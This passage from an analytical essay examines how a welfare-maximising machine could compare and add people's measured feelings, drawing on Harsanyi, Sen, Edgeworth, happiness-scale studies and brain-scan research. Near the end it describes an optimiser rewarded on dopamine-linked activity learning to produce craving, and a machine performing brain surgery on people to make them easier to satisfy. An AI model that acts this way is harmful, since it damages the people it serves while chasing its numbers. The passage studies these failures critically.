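Greaves notes that belief in the intrinsic value of equality gives a principled reason to reject the last premise. Suppose that one coin toss gives Ana 10 and Chen 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Another gives both of them 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Each person has the same even chance of 10 or 0 in both tosses, so the premise makes the tosses equally good. Someone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the second, because it always leaves Ana and Chen equal.

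The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected instead that, even if the theorem holds, it adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities without showing that these measure well-being. Suppose that the scores from 0 to 10 measure well-being correctly and that everyone's utility gets the same multiplier. The theorem is still compatible with ranking either P or Q higher, depending on how the three people compare gambles. If their utilities are proportional to the square roots of their scores, so that a certain 2.5 is as good as an even chance of 10 or 0, the sum of utilities is higher under Q. If their utilities are proportional to the scores themselves, so that a certain 5 is as good as that even chance, the sum is higher under P.

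Greaves defends Harsanyi here. She argues that before decision theory, the word "well-being" was indeterminate between several ways of putting numbers on the same ranking. In her view, Harsanyi proposed one way of making the word precise, so he didn't confuse his utilities with a quantity everyone already understood. On this account, the dispute is largely about what "well-being" means.

Her defence does less to justify adding affective signals. A machine that adds them gets its numbers from faces, reports or brain activity rather than from lotteries, so its designers have already chosen another scale. The theorem supports adding those numbers only if each person's signal increases linearly with their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and even then it leaves open how much each person's signal should count.

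Greaves accepts the related criticism that the theorem supports at most a weighted sum. Each person's utilities come from that person's lotteries alone, so there is no basis for comparing the size of Chen's unit with the size of Ana's. The theorem therefore permits a weight of 1 on Chen's points, which favours P, or a weight of 2, which favours Q. Other theorists have derived equal weights by adding a premise that swapping people's identities makes no difference.

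As Nebel explains it, the philosopher John Broome fills this gap by using the theorem's conclusion to determine how to compare people. On his view, someone who judges that a benefit to Chen counts for more than some benefit to Ana also settles how the two benefits compare in size. This may be a good account of what people do when they compare, but it doesn't help a machine's designers, because they would have to make the judgement before the machine had a sum to maximise.

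### Partial comparability

In 1970, Sen proposed specifying a range of exchange rates between people's points and accepting a ranking only when every rate in the range supports it. This is a middle position between assuming that a point is worth exactly the same to everyone and assuming that people's points can't be compared at all.

The total is higher under P whenever one of Chen's points is worth less than 1.5 of Ana's. If observers agree that the rate is between 0.5 and 1.2, they can say that P is better without narrowing it further. If they can only agree that it is between 0.5 and 2, they can't rank the two policies.

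People can tolerate some unranked options. An optimiser built to carry out the highest-scoring option can't choose when its leading options are unranked against each other, so its designers would have to give it another instruction, such as leaving things as they are or asking someone. Many designers will be tempted to pick one exchange rate by a fixed procedure instead.

### Recipes for a common scale

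Range normalisation, the best-known rule, rescales each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. If P and Q are the only options, Ana gets 1 under P and 0 under Q, and Chen gets the opposite. Ben is indifferent, so his scores have no range to rescale. He can get any constant score for both options, and P and Q tie.

The result is a tie because range normalisation divides each person's gain by that person's own range. With only two options, the gain is the whole range, so everyone who has a preference contributes exactly one point to the option they prefer. This turns the scores into a majority vote that ignores how intense anyone's need is. Chen would contribute the same single point if Q lifted him from 0 to 10, and Ana would still cancel him out if her score fell by only a hundredth of a point. Two people with losses that small would outvote him.

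Another rule, equal variance, shifts each person's scores to average zero across the options and divides them by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. With only two options here, it also produces a tie. Sen has noted that one could instead make each person's scores add up to 1. Ana would get 0.6 and 0.4, Ben 0.5 twice, and Chen 0.33 and 0.67.

| Recipe | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
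| Scores as given | 18 | 17 |
| Range normalisation, leaving out Ben | 1 | 1 |
| Equal variance | 0 | 0 |
| Each person's scores add up to 1 | 1.43 | 1.57 |

The first two normalisations also depend on which other options are on the list. Suppose the list also includes a policy R that would leave the three at 0, 7 and 2. Nobody does better under R than under P or Q, so there is no reason to choose it. But it widens Ana's range to 9 points, which shrinks her normalised loss under Q to a third of a point while Chen's gain stays at 1, so range normalisation now selects Q. If the extra policy is instead S, which gives 6, 7 and 0, Chen's range widens and range normalisation selects P. Equal variance also selects Q when R is added and P when S is added.

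Another problem with equal variance is that adding near-copies of an option can change the result. With P, Q, R and S on the list, it favours Q. If the list contains twenty trivially different versions of S, it favours P. The copies do not affect range normalisation. A powerful optimiser considers enormous numbers of nearly identical actions, and there is no obvious way to decide how many separate options to count them as.

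### One person, one vote

Unlike range normalisation, Hibbard's version doesn't stretch each person's ratings to fill the range from 0 to 1. If the three people's ratings were a tenth of their scores, the average would be 0.60 under P and 0.57 under Q, with no tie. The same limits cap everyone's contribution, but a person who uses only the numbers from 0.4 to 0.6 can move the sum a fifth as much as someone who uses the whole scale.

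Hibbard defends the shared limits as a fair way to settle disagreements. He adds that a person who gives every future the same rating, low or high, has no effect on what the machine does. That is true of an average, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change how they compare. Under maximin, however, someone who rated everything at 0.1 could hold the minimum at 0.1 in nearly every future, and the machine would have little reason to prefer one future to another.

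This argument defends a voting procedure, and elections do work without anybody measuring how strongly voters feel. But it doesn't show that the sum measures how well people are doing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn more generally that the sum of people's stated preferences may not track their welfare.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman offered a stronger argument for range normalisation in 1995, as part of an attack on the idea that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo, 2026) includes a language model's summary of Hausman's paper, and Hausman called the summary accurate. Hausman argues that if welfare is only the satisfaction of preferences, then two people at the bottom of their rankings are equally badly off, because neither has any preference satisfied, and two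 people at the top are equally well off. If their scales have a top and a bottom and meaningful gaps in between, setting everyone's bottom to 0 and top to 1 is the only correct way to compare them. These rankings cover everything a person has conceived of, not just the options on offer, so adding R to the list would make no difference.

But Hausman thinks the results are unacceptable. People who are good at imagining bliss count as worse off because their actual lives fall further below their top. Bringing everyone 90% of the way to their top gives far more to the greedy than to the undemanding. He concludes that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that he hasn't shown that no other recipe is possible. Hausman also requires a theory of welfare to permit ethically acceptable comparisons, and she adds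 that this requirement can undermine other plausible theories too.

Hausman's argument for range normalisation doesn't carry over to feelings, because it assumes that preference satisfaction is only a place in a ranking. Pain has an intensity, so two people can each be in the worst pain they are capable of while one of them suffers more. Hausman discusses a thermometer analogy that shows the problem. Ethanol freezes at about −114 °C and boils at about 78 °C, so at 20 °C it is 70% of the way up its range, while water is 20% of the way up, even though the two are equally hot. If Chen's feelings could run from −90 to 10 and Ana's from 0 to 10, range normalisation would value a two-point gain for Chen at 0.02 and a three-point loss for Ana at 0.3. Each point would count a tenth as much for Chen as for Ana, even though he is capable of much worse suffering.

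### What complete knowledge of the brain would settle

Jevons thought no evidence could reveal how strongly another mind feels. A superintelligence that knew the state of every brain would have evidence he had not considered, and it could replace Harsanyi's rough estimates of V with much better ones.

The superintelligence would still have to find out which feature of the brain measures the intensity of a feeling. Suppose two candidates, how fast certain cells fire and how much they fire in total, both match everything each person says and does about their own feelings. Chen has twice as many of these cells as Ana or Ben. If the firing rate is the right measure, his scores stand and the total score is higher under P. If total firing is the right measure, his scores should double and the total score is higher under Q. Further scans of the same kind wouldn't show which measure is right, because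 the two differ only in how they compare one person's feelings with another's.

The machine could favour the simpler theory, or the one that fits better with the rest of neuroscience, as scientists usually do. Where two brains are almost identical, every plausible measure will give nearly the same answer, and it would be unreasonable to insist that one person might feel a thousand times more than the other. Better knowledge would probably narrow the range of exchange rates, as in Sen's proposal, and often that would be enough, though the range might stay wide between very different brains. In the 1955 paper, Harsanyi likewise holds that whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgements depends on the available facts about individuals.

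Suppose the machine established beyond reasonable doubt that Chen feels everything twice as strongly as the other two. Its designers would still have to decide whether that should change what it does. If they use the total, doubling Chen's scores to correct for this moves the machine from P to Q. The same correction has no effect under range normalisation, because it also doubles the range that Chen's scores are divided by. The total gives more weight to whoever feels more, while range normalisation aims to give everyone an equal say. The designers could disagree about which is fair even if they knew every fact about Chen's brain.

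## Whether measured feelings share a common scale

Whether one of Chen's points is worth two of Ana's is partly a factual question. Researchers have tried to answer it by studying the smallest changes people can feel, the way people fill in surveys, comparisons between feelings and other sensations, and brain scans.

### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

The unit that Ng borrows dates from Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which counts every just-perceivable increase in pleasure equally, whoever feels it. Edgeworth imagined a machine, the hedonimeter, that continuously records how intense someone's pleasure is. The area between its curve and a zero line is that person's happiness over the period. He thought a utilitarian should maximise the sum of these areas for everyone, over all time. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) traces the idea to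 psychophysics, the study of how sensations grow with the stimuli that cause them.

Edgeworth argued that just-perceivable increments of pleasure are equal. If someone prefers one such increment to another, they must find it more pleasurable. But an increment that is perceptibly larger than another must contain at least two just-perceivable increments, so it can't be a single one. He didn't regard this as a proof, and compared the assumption of equality to the rule in probability theory that cases count as equally likely when we see no difference between them.

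The argument is about one person comparing their own pleasures, and nobody can directly compare their own pleasure with someone else's. Edgeworth granted that we only infer other people's increments of pleasure, but replied that averaging many measurements would make up for the uncertainty. Averaging helps count the increments, but it doesn't determine how much each one is worth.

Two people with the same number of noticeable steps can feel different amounts of pleasure, because a person notices a change only when it stands out from the random variation in their own judgement. Suppose Ana and Chen get exactly the same pleasure from a meal, 20 units on some true but unobservable scale. Ana notices changes as small as 2 units, while Chen is less attentive and notices only changes of at least 4. Edgeworth's count would then be ten steps for Ana and five for Chen. The count can mislead even within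 one person. The psychologist S. S. Stevens found that doubling the number of noticeable steps between silence and a tone makes the tone sound much more than twice as loud.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) defend the idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*. They argue that the limits of human perception can be measured, and that just-noticeable differences determine a person's utility function almost uniquely. A machine using this method would not have to rely on what people say. But the method uses data about choices, so it measures what people want more directly than how they feel.

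### What a survey answer hides

Most evidence about feelings comes from surveys, and a survey answer gives only a rank. "Very happy" is above "pretty happy", but the words don't specify how far above. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, show that conclusions about happiness can depend heavily on that distance.

Take two villages with ten residents each.

| Answer | North | South |
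|---|---|---|
| Not too happy | 0 | 5 |
| Pretty happy | 10 | 1 |
| Very happy | 0 | 4 |
| Average, scoring the answers 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Average, scoring the answers 1, 2, 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Both ways of scoring keep the answers in the right order, but North is happier under one and South under the other, and the survey can't show which scoring is right.

Economists often try to fill this gap by assuming that the feelings behind the answers follow a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang point out that this settles which group is happier on average only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose North's curve has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and South's has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing every level of feeling x with eˣ changes nobody's rank, but it puts South ahead. The average of eˣ over a bell curve is e raised to the mean plus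 half the variance, so it is about 4.5 for North and 7.6 for South. Stretching the top of the scale raises the average more for the group with more extreme feelings.

Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine areas of happiness research using transformations of this kind that they considered plausible. The working paper *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* lists the areas, which include differences between countries, the effects of marriage, children and disability, and the claim that happiness is lowest in middle age. Bond and Lang also tested whether different groups turn feelings into answers in the same way, and the tests consistently rejected that assumption. The reversals show that the scale might be uneven, but the test results are more worrying for a machine that adds people's scores because they suggest that people aren't all using the same scale.

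### How uneven the scale is in practice

A transformation of feelings data can be mathematically possible without being a plausible description of how people answer. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close feelings data come to being true quantities, instead of asking whether they are quantities or only ranks.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) define a measure of unevenness that runs from 0, for evenly spaced answers, to 1, for the most uneven spacing possible. They then calculate how uneven the spacing must at least be for each published result to change sign. Some results keep their sign under any spacing, because the comparison goes the same way wherever the scale is cut in two. The comparison between the villages can be reversed, because South has more people above the upper cut but also more below the lower one.

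In Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment, people departed only mildly from even spacing. Kaiser and Lepinteur took the upper end of these departures as the limit of plausible scale use and applied it to 3,430 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing in leading economics journals. About 20% of the estimates could change sign within that limit, and about 60% could if any spacing was allowed. Bond and Lang are therefore right that such reversals are possible, but most estimates keep their sign under realistic assumptions.

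Findings about the size of effects are less robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur report that the amount of extra income needed to make up for losing a job can vary by a factor of ten within the plausible range. That uncertainty is tolerable for a government that only wants to know whether unemployment hurts, but a machine that maximises a total must use this ratio to decide whether to spend a given budget on creating jobs or raising incomes.

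They also assume in their calculations that everyone spaces the answers roughly the same way. They list comparability between people as a separate concern.

### What the numbers predict

If the numbers people give for their feelings were arbitrary, they shouldn't predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) tested this in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, using about 700,000 observations from surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Germany, Britain and Australia over 20 to 34 years. Each year people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and Kaiser and Oswald checked who had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital a year later.

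The single rating predicted better than a whole set of economic and social facts, such as income, education, marital status and number of children, in 9 of 12 comparisons. The margins were often thin. For moving house in Germany, the rating explained 9.1% of the variation and the other facts 8.9%. The gap was proportionally largest for British jobs, at 4.4% against 2.0%. The chance of leaving also fell fairly steadily with each extra point of satisfaction, as one would expect if the points were about equally spaced.

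These comparisons adjust for each person's average. If Chen always gives low numbers and Ana always gives high ones, the adjustment removes that difference. The result therefore supports comparing Chen's ratings from one year to the next, but offers little support for comparing Chen's with Ana's. The unadjusted graphs, which mix different people, look much the same. This is mild evidence of a shared scale, because wildly different scales should blur the pattern. But people who feel equally bad about a job may also differ in how readily they quit. In Oxford Sparks' *Feelings 'ratings' are highly predictive of future behaviour*, Kaiser suggests checking next whether the pattern differs between men and women or between age groups.

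Kaiser and Oswald concluded that people behave as though they can sense a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues reject this inference in *Discourse on measurement*. They point out that the number of Beach Boys records someone has bought would predict arthritis and heart disease, because it correlates with age, but doesn't measure health. The analogy is a little unfair to satisfaction ratings, since respondents are at least asked about the thing the ratings are supposed to measure, but a number can still predict behaviour well without its units having a fixed size.

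### Calibrating one person's scale against another's

Researchers can test whether people use a rating scale differently by asking them all to rate the same short descriptions of invented people, called anchoring vignettes. If Danes rate an invented widower's life satisfaction higher than Italians do, Danes probably give higher ratings to the same life, and researchers can adjust for this when comparing how Danes and Italians rate their own lives. Viola Angelini and colleagues applied this method in 2014 to people aged 50 and over in ten European countries. Differences in scale use explained a large part of the gaps in reported life satisfaction between countries, and correcting for them changed the countries' ranking.

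The correction works only if Danes and Italians imagine the same widower and judge him by the standards they apply to themselves. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) broadened the method with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for every respondent. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in scale use that correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for these differences changed some standard results about wellbeing but not others.

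The correction could change the result for the three people in the running example. Suppose Ana's and Ben's ratings of the same set of pictures run from 2 to 9, and Chen's from 3 to 6.5. Chen's range is half as wide, so an engineer might double his points, and the total would then favour policy Q over P. This assumes that someone who is cautious in rating pictures is equally cautious in rating feelings. It also corrects only how Chen reports his feelings, and picture ratings can't show whether he feels everything more intensely than the others do.

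### Matching feelings to other sensations

The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk ran into the same problem in her work on taste. Words such as "strong" are relative to what a person is used to, just as a hot day in Oslo is cooler than a hot day in Cairo. Two people can both call a drink "very sweet" even though one of them tastes far more sweetness than the other.

Bartoshuk's remedy was magnitude matching, in which participants judge a taste against something unrelated to taste, usually the loudness of a tone. The method is most revealing when it compares supertasters, who find a compound called PROP intensely bitter, with nontasters, who barely taste it. In her account, nontasters matched the sweetness of a cola to a tone of about 80 decibels, and supertasters matched it to one of about 90. An increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud, so the cola tasted about twice as sweet to the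 supertasters, a difference that ordinary labels would have shrunk or hidden.

The method works only if hearing is unrelated to taste. Some supertasters hear tones as louder than others do, but if nontasters vary in the same way, the variation cancels out when researchers average over each group. Comparing two individuals involves no such averaging, so if Ana matches a pleasure to a louder tone than Chen does, she may feel more pleasure, or she may hear less well.

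Finding an unrelated standard is also harder for pleasure in general than for sweetness. The mind Jevons imagined, which feels everything a thousand times more strongly, would presumably hear the tone as louder too, and so match its joys to the same tones as everyone else.

### Pleasure in the brain

A brain scan doesn't require people to describe or rate their feelings, but researchers still have to know what the activity stands for. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, and he uses these reactions as a sign of liking. Injecting an opioid drug into a spot of about a cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, can double or triple the reactions. Berridge calls such places hedonic hotspots. Raising dopamine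 makes rats work harder for sugar, but doesn't make them lick their lips more.

The distinction between wanting and liking matters if an AI is rewarded based on brain data. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain" as one way to use brain scans in training AI models. If engineers based the reward on activity that follows dopamine, the AI would learn to produce craving, which people with addictions can feel strongly for drugs they no longer enjoy. Activity in the brain's pleasure hotspots would be a better source of reward, but it doesn't provide a common unit for comparing people. Similarly, if a rat licks three times as much as before, we can tell that it likes the sugar more, but not how its pleasure compares with another rat's.

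Pain offers the most direct test of whether scans can compare people, because researchers can give everyone the same stimulus. In 2003, Robert Coghill and colleagues applied a 49 °C probe to the legs of 17 volunteers, whose pain ratings ranged from about 1 to nearly 9 out of 10. The most sensitive volunteers showed more frequent and stronger activity than the least sensitive in several areas of the cortex, including the anterior cingulate, which researchers associate with how unpleasant pain is. This suggests that the ratings reflected real differences in experience.

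A later study didn't support this finding. In 2022 Marie-Eve Hoeppli and colleagues, Coghill among them, scanned 101 people during painful stimuli. The scans detected small changes in the strength of the stimulus, but no activity that tracked the differences between people's ratings. This study had six times as many participants as the earlier one, so its result deserves more weight.

The differences in pain may still be real. Scanners measure blood flow, which varies between people for reasons unrelated to feeling, and the relevant patterns may be too fine for a scanner to pick up. Hoeppli and colleagues take the ratings seriously, partly because people who reported more pain also reported correspondingly larger changes when the stimulus changed slightly. But the same thing would happen if those people merely used bigger numbers, since doubling every rating also doubles the differences between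 ratings.

Decoders, which are programs that learn which pattern of activity across the brain goes with a reported feeling, do somewhat better than single brain areas. In 2022 Xiaochun Han and colleagues assessed a well-known pain decoder on 295 people from eight studies. Its standardised effect size was very large (1.45) for predicting how one person's pain varied from moment to moment, but 0.49 for differences between people. For unpleasant emotion, Luke Chang and colleagues (2015) trained a decoder on 121 people who looked at disturbing pictures and tested it on another 61. It told strong from weak negative emotion with 93.5% accuracy. That is impressive, but telling a strong reaction from a weak one is easier than telling which of two people's strong reactions is stronger.

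Decoders learn from people's ratings, so they can pick up people's habits of scale use. Training a decoder on many other people can partly avoid this. Applied to Chen, such a decoder estimates what a typical person with his brain activity would report, regardless of how Chen himself uses the scale. This puts everyone on one scale if equal activity means equal feeling in different brains. The scans can't confirm that assumption, because the only check on the decoder is another set of ratings.

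### Moments and memories

Even with a perfect hedonimeter, we would have to choose between adding up people's feelings moment by moment and using how they remember them. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, the extra minute added discomfort, but patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. The following invented pain scores show how this can happen.

| Procedure | Pain in each minute | Sum | Average of worst and last minutes |
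|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4, 8, 7 | 19 | 7.5 |
| Long | 4, 8, 7, 3 | 22 | 5.5 |

The long procedure includes everything in the short one plus an extra minute of pain, so its total pain is higher. It still scores better under the rule that predicts how people remember the procedures.

People also choose based on what they remember. In a 1993 experiment, Kahneman and colleagues had 32 men hold a hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. A machine that followed their choices would therefore give most of them more pain.

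Adding up ratings of different moments makes sense only if the ratings are proportional to how good or bad the moments feel, and a minute rated 8 might be far more than twice as bad as a minute rated 4. Kahneman suggested using duration to rescale the ratings. If someone judges one minute at level 8 to be as bad as three minutes at level 6, then level 8 should get three times the value of level 6. Repeating this for other levels turns that person's ranked ratings into values that can be added. The method doesn't show how one person's values compare with another's, because Jevons's point applies to duration too, and someone whose pains were all twice as intense could make the same trade-offs.

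### One person, two groups, two individuals

Comparisons within one person are the best supported, because ratings predict what that person later does and decoders track changes in their pain. These comparisons are least reliable over long periods, because someone who recovers from a long depression may then mean something different by a rating of 7.

Comparisons between large groups can be good enough for many purposes, because individual differences in how people use the scale average out. Suppose the worth of a point varies between people, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. One person's points could easily be worth twice another's, but the average over a group of 10,000 would differ from 1 by only about 0.005. This holds if the way people use the scale is unrelated to which group they belong to and to how much they stand to gain. The vignette study suggests that scale use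 sometimes differs by country, so a comparison between countries needs a correction, unlike one between two randomly chosen halves of a town.

If Ana, Ben and Chen each represented 10,000 randomly chosen people, a machine could be fairly confident that each of Chen's points was worth less than 1.5 of Ana's, which is enough to rank P above Q by the total. If they are three individuals, the true figure could easily be above or below 1.5. Calibration questions, matched tones and scans would each narrow the range somewhat, but none could rule out that Chen feels things more strongly.

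## Why a total favours those who gain most

Suppose further research shows that Chen really does gain more than other people from the same things. In the choice between P and Q, giving his points extra weight helped the person who was worst off. But when a machine divides money, medicine or attention, the same extra weight can lead it to give Chen most of them even if he is already doing well.

The total doesn't depend on who has which signal, so a machine that maximises it gives each unit of resources to the person whose signal will rise most. The resulting inequality depends on how much people differ and how quickly their gains shrink as they receive more.

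### Dividing a fixed stock

Suppose a machine has a fixed stock of resources, and person i's signal depends only on the amount x that they receive:

sᵢ(x) = aᵢ × x^(1−g) / (1−g)

Here aᵢ is the person's conversion efficiency, which sets how much their signal rises for each unit they receive, and g measures how fast the gains diminish. If g is 0, the hundredth unit helps as much as the first. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so aᵢ ln x takes its place, and each doubling of a person's resources adds the same amount to their signal. (The formula gives negative scores when g is above 1, but this doesn't matter for a total over a fixed group.)

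One more unit raises person i's signal by about aᵢ × x^(−g). The total is highest when this increase is the same for everyone, because otherwise the machine could raise the total by moving a unit from someone who would lose less to someone who would gain more. Each person's share is therefore proportional to aᵢ^(1/g).

Now suppose that Chen is one of ten people and is ten times as efficient as each of the others.

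| g | Chen's share | Share of each other person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 53% | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.01% |

As g approaches 0, Chen's share approaches everything.

If the machine starts from equal shares, the next unit does ten times as much for Chen as for Ana, so the machine moves resources from her to him. Each further unit does less for Chen, and each unit Ana loses matters more to her. At g = 1, his gain from another unit equals her loss when he has ten times as much as she does. Diminishing returns make the machine stop sooner, but Chen gets more than a tenth of the stock at any value of g.

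Maximising the total can greatly reduce the others' signals. With 100 units to divide and g = 0.5, equal shares give Chen a signal of 63 and each of the others 6.3, for a total of 120. The division with the highest total gives Chen 192 and each of the others 1.9, for a total of 209.

One unusually efficient person matters less in a large population. Against eight billion others, Chen would have to be eight billion times as efficient to receive half of everything at g = 1, about 90,000 times at g = 0.5, and about 300 times at g = 0.25. People probably don't naturally differ by nearly that much, so among ordinary humans the total rule is more likely to produce widespread inequality than to give one person nearly everything.

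### Edgeworth on capacity for pleasure

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth reached the same conclusion by imagining resources handed out in small increments. Everyone starts with just enough to bring them to zero happiness. The first increment goes to a person with the highest capacity for happiness, and the next to another person of the same capacity, because the first would now gain slightly less. Eventually the people in this group have so much that another increment would add more happiness if it went to someone with the next-highest capacity. People with equal capacity therefore receive equal amounts, and people with more capacity receive more.

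Edgeworth used this to defend the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex, which he thought had a utilitarian basis in "supposed differences of capacity". He had little evidence for these differences beyond a theory that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution. Accurate measurements would correct his prejudices, but a machine that maximised the total would still give more to whoever was measured as having more capacity.

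He thought that in a famine even people of unequal capacity should receive equal amounts, because no refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation. But under the formula above, at g = 1, Chen gets 53% of the stock however small it is, because his efficiency multiplies the harm he suffers from hunger as well as his pleasures. Equal rations would follow only if starvation were about equally bad for everyone.

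Edgeworth also noticed that if gains didn't diminish, even equally capable people might receive different amounts. Suppose ten identical people share 100 units, and each person's signal equals the square of what they receive. Giving each of them 10 units produces a total of 1,000, while giving all 100 to one person produces 10,000. A machine maximising the total would therefore give everything to one person, even though all ten are identical.

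### Sen's pleasure-wizard

The total rule has a reputation for favouring equality, because economists used it to argue for taking from the rich to give to the poor. That argument works only if rich and poor people would get similar benefits from similar amounts of money.

Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, calls such equality a matter of "serendipity". Equalising what the next unit would do for each person also equalises how well off they are if everyone has the same curve, but it may not if the curves differ. In his example, a disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. Maximising the total requires giving the pleasure-wizard more income, so the disabled person has less income as well as getting less utility from any given amount. At g = 0.5, the pleasure-wizard would receive four-fifths of the income, and their signal would be four times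 the disabled person's, compared with twice under equal incomes.

Sen's objection concerns people who are worse off at a given income and also gain less from an increase. He doesn't claim that disabled people always gain less. If extra money would buy someone a wheelchair that let them leave the house, they might gain more than anybody else, and the total rule would favour them. His objection also doesn't require always putting the worse-off person first, since a rule that gave any weight to being worse off would already differ from the total.

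Designers could avoid the problem by rescaling everyone's signals so that a one-point gain had the same moral importance for each person. Sen accepts that few people would object to maximising a total on such a scale, because the scale already contains the moral judgement. But if the designers reduced Chen's numbers to stop him receiving too much, those numbers would no longer measure his feelings.

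### Nozick's monster

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined the extreme case, "utility monsters" who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it. Maximising total utility would then seem to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" (quoted in Chappell, 2021, *Negative Utility Monsters*).

Chen's gains diminish, but Nozick's monster can keep gaining. Suppose nine people each have the signal ln x when they hold x units, and the monster gains one point from every unit, however many it already has. The total is highest when each of the nine gets one unit, because any more would add less than a point, and the monster gets the rest. If the stock grows from 100 units to 1,000, the monster's portion rises from 91 to 991 and the other nine get nothing extra, which makes this case worse than the one with Chen. If the monster gains 100 points per unit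 instead, each of the nine keeps only a hundredth of a unit.

Derek Parfit, another philosopher, doubted that anyone could imagine such a creature, because it is hard to picture a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life (reported in Shulman and Bostrom, 2020, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*). Chappell adds that readers may be imagining a creature whose wellbeing has a modest upper limit. Sacrificing everyone to that creature would reduce total wellbeing, so a utilitarian would be horrified too.

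Giving the monster an extremely long life doesn't clearly fix the thought experiment. Chappell thinks it would be irrational to trade fifty more good years for a coin toss between a hundred years and instant death. This suggests a hundred years aren't worth twice as much as fifty, perhaps because people can complete their most important projects in a normal lifespan.

This reply may explain the intuition, but it doesn't constrain a machine, which needs only numbers and doesn't have to imagine what they describe. The machine's behaviour depends on whether its scale has a ceiling. In the example with 100 units and g = 0.5, Chen receives the most when there is no ceiling. With a ceiling of 10, Chen would need only a quarter of a unit to reach the maximum, less than anyone else. The machine would divide the other 99.75 units among the remaining nine people, whose signals would rise to 6.7.

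But a ceiling on each moment's signal doesn't limit the sum over time. One person who lives for a thousand years at a signal of 10 adds more to that sum than ten people who each live for ninety years at 10. Designers could also limit each person's lifetime sum, but then extra years would add nothing once someone reached the limit.

### Accepting the result

Some utilitarians accept that the monster should have the resources. If its gain really exceeds everybody else's combined loss, then refusing means choosing the larger loss. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* calls this too demanding to be the default position and suggests accepting it only if every alternative fails.

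Chappell makes the monster's claim to resources easier to accept by having it start out badly off. His "Negative Utility Monster" lives for an extremely long time, can't die, and suffers immensely at every moment. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Nobody owns the resources yet, so giving them to the monster takes nothing from anyone. Chappell finds it plausible that the monster should get all of them, and many readers will probably agree.

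He then considers a harder case in which people must give up their own resources, and even their lives, to relieve the monster's suffering. To set aside concerns about future generations, he supposes humanity is about to end anyway. He finds the utilitarian answer less obvious here but still defensible, since the monster would otherwise suffer only because other people happened to have the resources first.

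Chappell also discusses a smaller case, in which one being has a wellbeing of −220 and nine others have −200. Each of ten resources can raise the worst-off being by two points or any other being by one. Giving all ten to the worst-off being leaves everyone at −200, for a total of −2,000. Giving one to each leaves the worst-off being at −218 and the others at −199, for a total of −2,009. Chappell thinks equal sharing would unfairly ignore the greater need, though some people prefer it.

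His examples undermine the idea that one individual's interests can never outweigh everyone else's, but they give less support to using a total as an objective. Chappell suggests that people react differently to the two monsters because they think a benefit matters more when the recipient is badly off. A machine that adds signals counts raising someone from −100 to −50 exactly as much as raising someone from 50 to 100. It would therefore give a blissful monster the same priority as one in agony for the same gain. Favouring the worst off can instead impose large losses on everyone else for a tiny improvement in one miserable life.

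### Making people more efficient

A powerful optimiser could change each person's efficiency, which this section has so far treated as fixed. Hibbard eventually conceded that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. When a machine maximises a total, altering one person also affects what everybody else receives.

Suppose ten identical people each have an efficiency of 1, the machine has 100 units to allocate, and g is again 0.5. Brain surgery that raises a person's efficiency to 10 uses 20 units. After any operations, the machine divides the remaining units to maximise the total.

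| Operations | Units left | Total | Each altered person | Each unaltered person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 63 | – | 6.3 |
| 1 | 80 | 187 | 171 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 60 | 223 | 107 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 40 | 222 | 72 | 0.7 |

The machine operates on two people. The signals of the other eight, who were no different at the start, fall from 6.3 to 1.1. If each operation used only 5 units, the machine would operate on all ten people and give each of them 5 units. Their signals would all rise to 45 and be equal again, but only because the machine had altered everyone's brain.

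Edgeworth anticipated a mild version of this. He thought that people could raise their capacity through education and that the most advanced were probably the most able to improve, so they "should advance most". An optimiser would similarly start with the people who take the fewest resources to alter for a given gain.

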